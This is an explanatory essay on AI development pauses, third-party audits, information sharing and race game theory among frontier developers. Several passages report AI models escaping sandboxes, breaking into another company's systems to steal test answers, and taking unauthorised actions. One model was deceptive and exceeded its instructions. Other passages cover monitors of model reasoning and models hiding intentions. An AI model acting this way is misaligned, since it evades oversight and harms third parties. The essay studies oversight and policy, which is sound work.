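# Do development pauses, third-party audits and information sharing make AI safer and more trusted?

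## What do pauses, outside audits and information sharing ask of AI developers?

People who want to make advanced AI safer often propose that the companies building it slow down or pause their work, let independent outsiders audit them, and share what they know about risks and accidents. Researchers, employees and chief executives have all made such proposals, and governments began to respond in 2026.

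Pauses, outside audits and information sharing concern frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests, so the systems that qualify change as the field advances. Its proposals mostly concern closed-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) stay with the developer. Anyone can download and copy an open-weight model, and a later pause would not affect those copies.

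### From training to release

In training, the developer uses enormous amounts of compute, the computing power that goes into training or running AI, to adjust a model until it predicts text well. The developer then has the model attempt tasks and rewards success (reinforcement learning). In many of these tasks the model works as an agent, taking actions with tools such as a web browser. The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use the model, often to write code or do AI research. External deployment, or release, gives customers access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, follows this division. It pairs research with sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), internal use with close monitoring and tests of alignment (whether a model's goals and conduct match what its developers intended), and release with protection against misuse and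 misbehaviour at scale.

AI models can be dangerous before they are released. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered one of the two, which, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

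Internal use can also reveal faults that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited use by staff in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests and monitoring based on the failures, and then restored limited access.

Some company rules already apply before a model is released. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not it is meant for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Towards safety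 cases for frontier AI training*, published a month later, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

### What each measure involves

A pause is a temporary stop to a stated activity, such as training, internal use or release. Its effect depends on what stops and what has to happen before work resumes. On September 20, 2026, for example, an agent in an OpenAI training run, which should have had access only to a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company then paused all other training, evaluation and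 tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences with further attacks. ChatGPT and the company's public API ran as usual, as the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 noted in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

Pacing means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable models without stopping all work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, distinguishes it from a pause. He describes pacing as companies continuing to train models but taking adequate time to align and safeguard them, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so. One possible tool is a waiting period, a fixed time that must pass before a newly trained model may be used for a stated purpose. A pause is not always more severe than pacing, since a two-week pause at one company could delay AI far less than a pacing rule that bound every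 developer for years.

Companies and journalists often treat audits and evaluations as the same thing. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In a third-party audit, an independent outsider uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices, and the audit may include many evaluations. If a test shows that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, an auditor would want to know whether the company tested the version it released, whether it left out worse results, and who in the company had the power to stop the release. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole organisations, including their computing hardware, internal use of models and safety decisions.

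In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants and sets out protocols for on-site work, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Auditors can use an assurance level to state how much confidence their findings warrant, which depends on the access, depth and duration of their work.

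The main question in information sharing is who should receive the information. Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests, abilities and risks. OpenAI also published its incident report on the September escape, which included a useful admission: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". But some details would help an attacker if published, and developers already withhold some of what they know about biological and chemical weapons risks for that reason. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest publishing redacted audit reports and giving complete ones to company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

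AI developers can also share information with rivals. Amodei argues that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. A company can do that properly only if it knows in some detail what went wrong, but sharing that detail may expose trade secrets. Governments can exchange warnings too. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to share information on AI dangers.

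### Four meanings of "effective"

People may call one of these measures effective for any of four reasons. It can delay a dangerous capability, lead someone to find and fix a fault, change how rival developers behave, or change how much the public trusts AI and the companies behind it.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. OpenAI's September pause gave its engineers a chance to close a hole in their network controls, but rivals can keep training when one company pauses, so the world may gain no time. According to Brundage and colleagues, government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Such testing succeeds at finding and fixing faults even if the public never hears of it.

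A developer's responsible practices can spread to its rivals or put it at a disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own recollection, without figures, and as chief executive he has a stake in the story. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits take money and time, so careless developers gain an advantage if only careful ones submit to them.

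Public trust needs the most care, because a rise in it is not always good. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whether the thing deserves that reliance. A company that honestly reports an escape may lose trust while its systems become safer, and a company that has changed nothing may gain trust by publishing a polished system card. Brundage and colleagues aim for "well-calibrated trust", which rises and falls with trustworthiness. By that standard, an audit succeeds if it makes people more suspicious of a careless developer.

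### Why the measures need one another

A joint pause needs someone to check that companies comply. Each company would fall behind if it stopped while a competitor secretly carried on, and outsiders may struggle to detect a secret training run. Nolan cites experts who say the companies therefore want neutral, government-backed guidance, with a way to verify that a slowdown is happening. Amodei sees embedded evaluators as the step that would make any promise about pacing verifiable.

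Outside auditors, in turn, depend on what companies disclose. Most outside assessments of AI still rely on public information and public products, Brundage and colleagues write, and such information rarely shows the exact test conditions or whether the company softened a bad result. Companies' disclosures also need outside checks, because someone reading a system card has little way to tell whether it is accurate or complete.

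How developers use the extra time also matters. Amodei thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He compares the idea to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers spent it on alignment.

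The objection to the earlier proposal is only partly fair, because it applies more to laboratory research than to building institutions. The Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind the 2023 call for a pause, wanted companies and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols subject to outside audit, while governments set up regulators and systems for tracking large pools of compute. None of this required studying a more capable model. The Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that such work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", but hoped that a pause would help create the political will for it.

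### From an open letter to a presidential summit

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. Other AI research and existing products could continue. The letter gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but no major developer paused. In autumn 2025, the Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. Soon afterwards, the AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

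Companies that favoured regulation had meanwhile asked for less. Amodei recalled in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that Anthropic and other safety advocates had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. He said these were "not enough" but had seemed to be all that was possible.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts how the mood changed over a few months. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On June 4, it became the first frontier developer to explicitly call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. It disclosed that its Claude models now wrote more than 80% of its code and warned of recursive self-improvement, a cycle in which AI systems do the research that produces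 more capable AI systems. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

A week later, on July 28, employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support international work on the technical methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Stan (2026) stressed in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

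The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch and later reached 1,386. Signatories included Amodei, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape its wording. Most employees did not sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an early count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind had signed, with senior people heavily represented.

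The request was modest, which probably helped, because people could support it whether or not they thought a slowdown was due. The signatories' comments show how much they disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", while Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, accused the statement's drafters of playing down the danger.

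By September, some of the same people wanted to slow down immediately. On September 12, after a prominent researcher had resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published his call for pacing. He proposed embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. Leaders of other large AI companies backed him within two days, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. But China called the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

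Trump was also unwilling to slow down. In the same week that he agreed with Xi to share information, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay ahead. The White House has since backed embedded evaluators in an accord on superintelligence, and on November 30 Amodei outlined a plan for legislation. Congress had passed little on AI under Republican control. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that this could change when Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, though the president might still not welcome a bill.

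## Why do competing developers find it hard to slow down?

*Pacing the Frontier* warned that a company can expect to lose by slowing down first, even if it believes everyone would be safer if AI advanced more slowly. Economists and AI researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when that expectation is right and what could change it.

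### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to pause or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one company's payoffs in invented units, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 4 | 1 |

If its rival pauses, a company gets 4 points for racing and 3 for pausing, because racing lets it take the market. If the rival races, the company gets 1 point for racing and 0 for pausing, because racing at least lets it keep up. Racing is better by one point in both cases, so a company would race even if it knew for certain that its rival had paused. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by both pausing.

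Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a government would fine the company or because the company sees an even chance that its own system will cause a disaster and wipe out its gains. Pausing is now better if the rival pauses (3 against 2), but racing is still better if the rival races (1 against 0). If the rival pauses with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. Pausing is at least as good as racing when 3*p* ≥ 1 + *p*, which means that *p* is at least one half.

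Penalties and verification therefore solve different parts of the problem. A penalty can make a company want to pause if its rival does. Verification gives it grounds to believe that the rival will. With a penalty alone, two companies that would both rather pause may race out of mutual suspicion. With verification alone, a company only learns that it has a chance to get ahead. (In practice a regulator also needs verification to know whom to fine.)

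*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the prisoner's dilemma as central to the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), but disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing sacrifices safety, that winning may be worth less than racers think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, a company may have selfish reasons to slow down. Much of the disagreement is then about how dangerous the technology is and how much the winner gets.

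### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Real developers can also cut some precautions and keep others. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

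A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 1 − *e* if a rival's does, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. The enmity *e* ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill and resources decide the race, and when it is small, a team can win by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Risk falls when enmity falls or when skill matters more. More surprisingly, it can rise when teams know more about each other. An example with two teams, where *e* = 1 and µ = 2, illustrates why.

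Suppose first that neither team knows how capable it or its rival is. Each expects to win half the time. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it also adds a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain, so both teams choose complete safety.

If each team knows its own capability, its best safety level is half that capability. A team with capability 0.5 wins only a quarter of the time, so it has little to lose by taking risks and chooses a safety level of 0.25. A team with capability 1.5 chooses 0.75. The danger comes when both teams are weak, because the winner will still have chosen a low safety level.

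When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the gap between the teams. At full enmity, teams consider defeat as bad as disaster, so the weaker team will drop every precaution to try to win. A leader with capability 1.9 and a rival at 1.8 must therefore keep its score, which is capability minus safety, at 1.8. This limits its safety level to 0.1, and the probability of disaster is 90%. If the leader had known only its own capability, it would have chosen a safety level of 0.95, and the probability would have been 5%.

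Public knowledge can also calm a race. A leader at 1.2 that sees its rival at 0.1 can afford complete safety, whereas it would have chosen 0.6 without knowing about the rival. Which effect is larger depends on the settings, as the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* show:

| Probability of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
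| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is never the most dangerous case in this model. But public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in the last row, so the paper's summary that danger grows the more teams know is too strong.

### Luck, and a chance to respond

The result also depends on the highest score always winning, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allow for luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models a race between two states. A number called decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. When decisiveness is infinite, the model becomes Armstrong's. When it is lower, neglecting safety improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so even close rivals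 take more care.

They agree with Armstrong and colleagues that enmity adds danger and that complete ignorance is safer than private knowledge. But they find public knowledge more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with enmity at 0.9, the two are equally risky when decisiveness is about 6, and public knowledge is safer below that.

One of the paper's historical examples is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1957 of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of this buildup, but the case is only an illustration, because it concerns how many weapons a country built and the model concerns how carefully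 it developed them.

It is hard to know how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that races become more decisive as the goal gets closer and the remaining steps become clearer. Recursive self-improvement could also make the race more decisive if it quickly turned a small lead in automated research into a large one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states are less careful when the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, because each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This fits AI well, since several companies run dangerous systems at once.

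In both models, each side makes a single choice, but AI developers can watch and respond to each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

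If this risk is smaller than the extra growth in profits that the firms get from racing together, they race. If it is larger than the extra growth that a firm gets from its own racing alone, pacing is stable and constant racing no longer is. If the risk falls between these two levels, either can happen, and a firm cannot bring about pacing just by slowing down. In one worked example, a leader that lets its rival catch up earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, if the rival keeps racing.

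Secrecy makes pacing harder. Developers have models in-house before releasing them, so a firm can speed up unseen and build a lead that its rival cannot undo. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay before rivals find out is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten that delay. Even with evaluators in place, the leader races on if AI is already far enough ahead of safety research, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

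This result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' because the two models concern different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong a rival is and have one chance to act on it. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm learns that its rival has started racing and can punish it by doing the same. Verification of a pause should therefore show whether companies are complying and, where possible, avoid revealing exactly how close they are to one another. A later section covers verification methods.

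### Promises with penalties

Developers could also make binding promises. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies developers who may agree to work safely and who face punishment only if they break that agreement. It builds on the race in *To regulate or not* (2019), where unsafe work is cheaper and faster, but a developer that takes the risk may lose its winnings in a disaster.

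If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster. If that probability is above 7/9, developers work safely without any rule. If it is below 1/3, they cut corners and are better off as a group for doing so. Between 1/3 and 7/9, they cut corners even though they would all do better if everyone worked safely.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers who copy whichever strategy has worked best. In the lower part of the middle range, the strategy that spreads is to sign the agreement, keep it if the other side signs, and punish those who break it. Developers using this strategy work unsafely against anyone who refuses to sign, so a developer gains nothing by refusing. When punishment is weak, some developers sign the agreement and then break it.

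In the simulations, regulation can also go too far. Punishing all unsafe work, whether or not the developer had promised anything, suppresses risk-taking at low levels of danger, where it is beneficial in the model. That conclusion assumes that disasters hurt only those who took the risk, so it does not apply to an AI-assisted cyberattack or pandemic, which would harm people outside the race. In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Fudenberg and their co-authors, a disaster hurts every competitor, but harm to people outside the race is still left out. Companies that coordinated perfectly in their own interest might therefore still go faster than the public would want.

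### Do the models fit AI companies?

Frontier developers are in some ways well placed to restrain themselves, because there are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and several of their leaders say they fear a disaster. Altman told reporters that pacing AI as models become more capable is "in everyone's interest", according to Axios. That is like saying that, in the two-company game, a company that races alone no longer scores 4.

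Developers' actions suggest that winning the race still matters a great deal to them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but points out that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf expects companies to revise voluntary commitments once these get in the way of business, and thinks that monitoring works only when a government can impose heavy fines. However, Anthropic's behaviour is also consistent with the models, because in a prisoner's dilemma even a company that is sincerely frightened races.

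*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people behave under this kind of pressure. In the experiment, 338 people played a repeated race in pairs. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more right away, but it raised the chance of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to how often players chose the unsafe move, and neither did their general attitude to risk.

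The rival's behaviour mattered more. Players were more likely to choose unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and more likely to switch to safe if their opponent had just played safe. The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play, the claim in the paper's title, is weaker. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and the researchers had not planned these tests in advance. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test whether fear of a shared disaster would hold people back.

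Restraint could spread if developers copy each other, but one careful company may not be enough to start it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three labs moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three follow a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the benefit is much smaller.

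Gan separates two reasons that labs race. They bear only part of the danger they create, and they want to beat their rivals to the prize. At the racing speed, another month of delay would lower the model's cumulative hazard by 0.083. Without the contest for the prize, a lab would delay a month for a reduction of only 0.0075. Gan concludes that most of the pressure to race comes from the contest. But the 18-month and 75% figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs would race at the assumed speed. The model is therefore better evidence about which policies address the incentive to race than about how strong that incentive is.

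The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit or penalties. In Gan's model, the audits can lower risk by getting labs to put more effort into safety, but the labs race as fast as before because extra speed is worth just as much to them. They would slow down if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, because none could then get ahead. But in practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

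### The "Race to the Top"

Customers can also change the payoffs, but only if someone exposes unsafe developers. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that the public finds out about an unsafe developer and refuses to use its products. In the two-company game, a company that raced alone would expect 2 instead of 4 if it had an even chance of losing everything this way. If the chance were above one in four, a company would do better to pause when its rival pauses.

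Amodei's strategy for Anthropic relies on rewards of this kind. In his "Race to the Top", a company shows that responsible practices are possible, and others copy them because recruits, customers and the media favour them. Rivals can also adopt the safety techniques that the company publishes. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, but that a company that leads also speeds up the whole field.

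In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) calls this a bad bargain. He says Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws other companies into both races. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", and notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can pull others upward. He also suspects that some recruits praise Anthropic's safety practices because they want to fit in there, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts talent.

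The objection is strong when the danger comes from speed itself. A company can publish a safety technique or admit evaluators without giving up much, and rivals may do the same if this attracts even a few recruits who admire it. Slowing down is a bigger sacrifice because the company can lose its lead, and Amodei says the strategy works somewhat less well without one. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic could commit to embedded evaluators by itself, but Amodei says some forms of coordination on pacing are legally difficult and will need government support.

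## What has happened when developers or scientists paused?

In the simplest race models, a company that stops alone only helps its rivals. When the Future of Life Institute asked all AI developers to pause in 2023, they carried on, much as those models predict. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work without waiting for a joint agreement. Most of these pauses lasted weeks and followed an accident or a bad test result.

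### The six months after the 2023 letter

The Institute's letter asked developers not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4 until about September 22, 2023. But Google said in May that it was already training its next model, Gemini. When it announced the finished model in December, it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and a week later Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, the same month.

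OpenAI's case is more ambiguous. Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, which is roughly what the letter's signatories had asked for. But he did not offer this as a response to the letter, which he criticised for lacking technical detail about where to pause. He also said that OpenAI was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues. An outsider could have credited the letter with a gap before OpenAI's next bigger model that was already in the company's schedule.

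An analysis in Lawfare concludes that the letter "changed nothing", and that each company kept going because it could not be confident that the others would pause too. That is probably part of the explanation, but Amodei had another reason not to pause. He thought researchers could learn little about safety from the models of the time.

Developers did take some steps of the kind the Institute wanted, although it is unclear whether the letter caused them. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would test models for safety before release, partly with outside experts. On September 19, Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its safety measures did not keep up with a model's abilities. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, the pressure described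 in the race models.

### Finished models that stayed in-house

Keeping a finished model from the public is a mild kind of pause, because the developer can still use the model and train its successor. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed releasing the original Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the new technology was. In the meantime, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and became the best-known company in the field.

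In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. Selected organisations could use it to secure their software, and Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, the company released Claude Fable 5, with similar abilities and added safeguards against misuse. Some use of Mythos during the limited release was reportedly offensive. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* cites a *Financial Times* report that the US National Security Agency was using the model to conduct cyberattacks.

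OpenAI later adopted a similar approach. It first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September and kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Amodei's "Race to the Top" would predict this, but OpenAI faced the same danger and might have chosen staged access anyway.

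Fable's release also led to a compulsory pause. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model, reportedly because researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every customer. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to RANE (2026), Fable would now hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8. The order took effect quickly and needed no agreement among companies, but it covered only Anthropic's models, so rivals could keep selling theirs.

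OpenAI went further in September and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly when OpenAI tested its alignment. Compared with earlier models, it was more deceptive and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. These faults were especially awkward because OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

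The commercial cost was probably modest. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, a week earlier. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. A company in more financial trouble could have seen the same test results and released the model.

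### Training pauses after accidents

After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, though smaller training runs and tests continued. When OpenAI announced this on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many jobs that did not yet meet its new security rules.

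OpenAI used the time to isolate the environments in which models run code, attack its own defences and extend its monitoring. It had previously monitored only the work it considered riskiest. The new system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. It is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

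Part of the system examines the model's written reasoning. However, Fortune (2026) cites research, including some by Anthropic, which found that this reasoning does not always reveal a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity abilities, and it slowed the release to add safety tests. It launched the model 27 days later, on September 3. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that defines "Critical". The policy barely covered accidents during training, so there were good reasons to update it, but OpenAI was revising its rules just as a model may have reached their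 highest level of danger.

On August 14, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 1, it revealed that it had paused some work after its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. It had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them. It had also shut down the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by then, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

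The two statements are compatible because the first was about whether growing capabilities required a pause and the second was about accidents. But anyone relying on public announcements in August would have thought that OpenAI had paused and Anthropic had not.

Anthropic said it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and required each team to meet security targets before returning. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these transfers began in April, months before the incidents, so they are poor evidence of what the pause achieved. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 instead presents them as a response to the incidents.

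Some people in the industry credited the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* statement with prompting both companies' pauses. But it could not have prompted OpenAI's first restrictions, because OpenAI imposed them immediately after a break-in that it disclosed a week before the statement appeared. Both companies had endorsed the statement, which may have made it easier for them to announce their pauses.

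OpenAI's second pause suggests that, after the first, the company had improved its ability to catch escapes more than its ability to prevent them. In August, it had described new network controls, some still unfinished, that should have prevented a single security failure from giving a model internet access. On September 20, 33 days later, an agent got out through a gap in the network filters, even though its training already penalised such escapes. The monitoring worked much better, with an alert within 15 minutes and a human reviewer examining the case three minutes later, according to 北京商报.

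OpenAI's pause on its most capable models lasted 11 days, until October 1. The company closed the gap at two layers of its defences. It also abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one with more alignment work. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes moving training into offline environments and using the company's strongest models to attack them. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer) and found new routes to the internet. OpenAI therefore had good reason to look for more gaps after closing the one that caused the pause.

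No rival announced a training pause during those 11 days. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had already told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought that the companies had not yet used their extra time for serious preventive controls.

### A delay without an accident

Anthropic's next delay did not follow an accident. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the text-prediction stage, which comes before reinforcement learning. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also announced an experimental 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model for some kinds of AI research.

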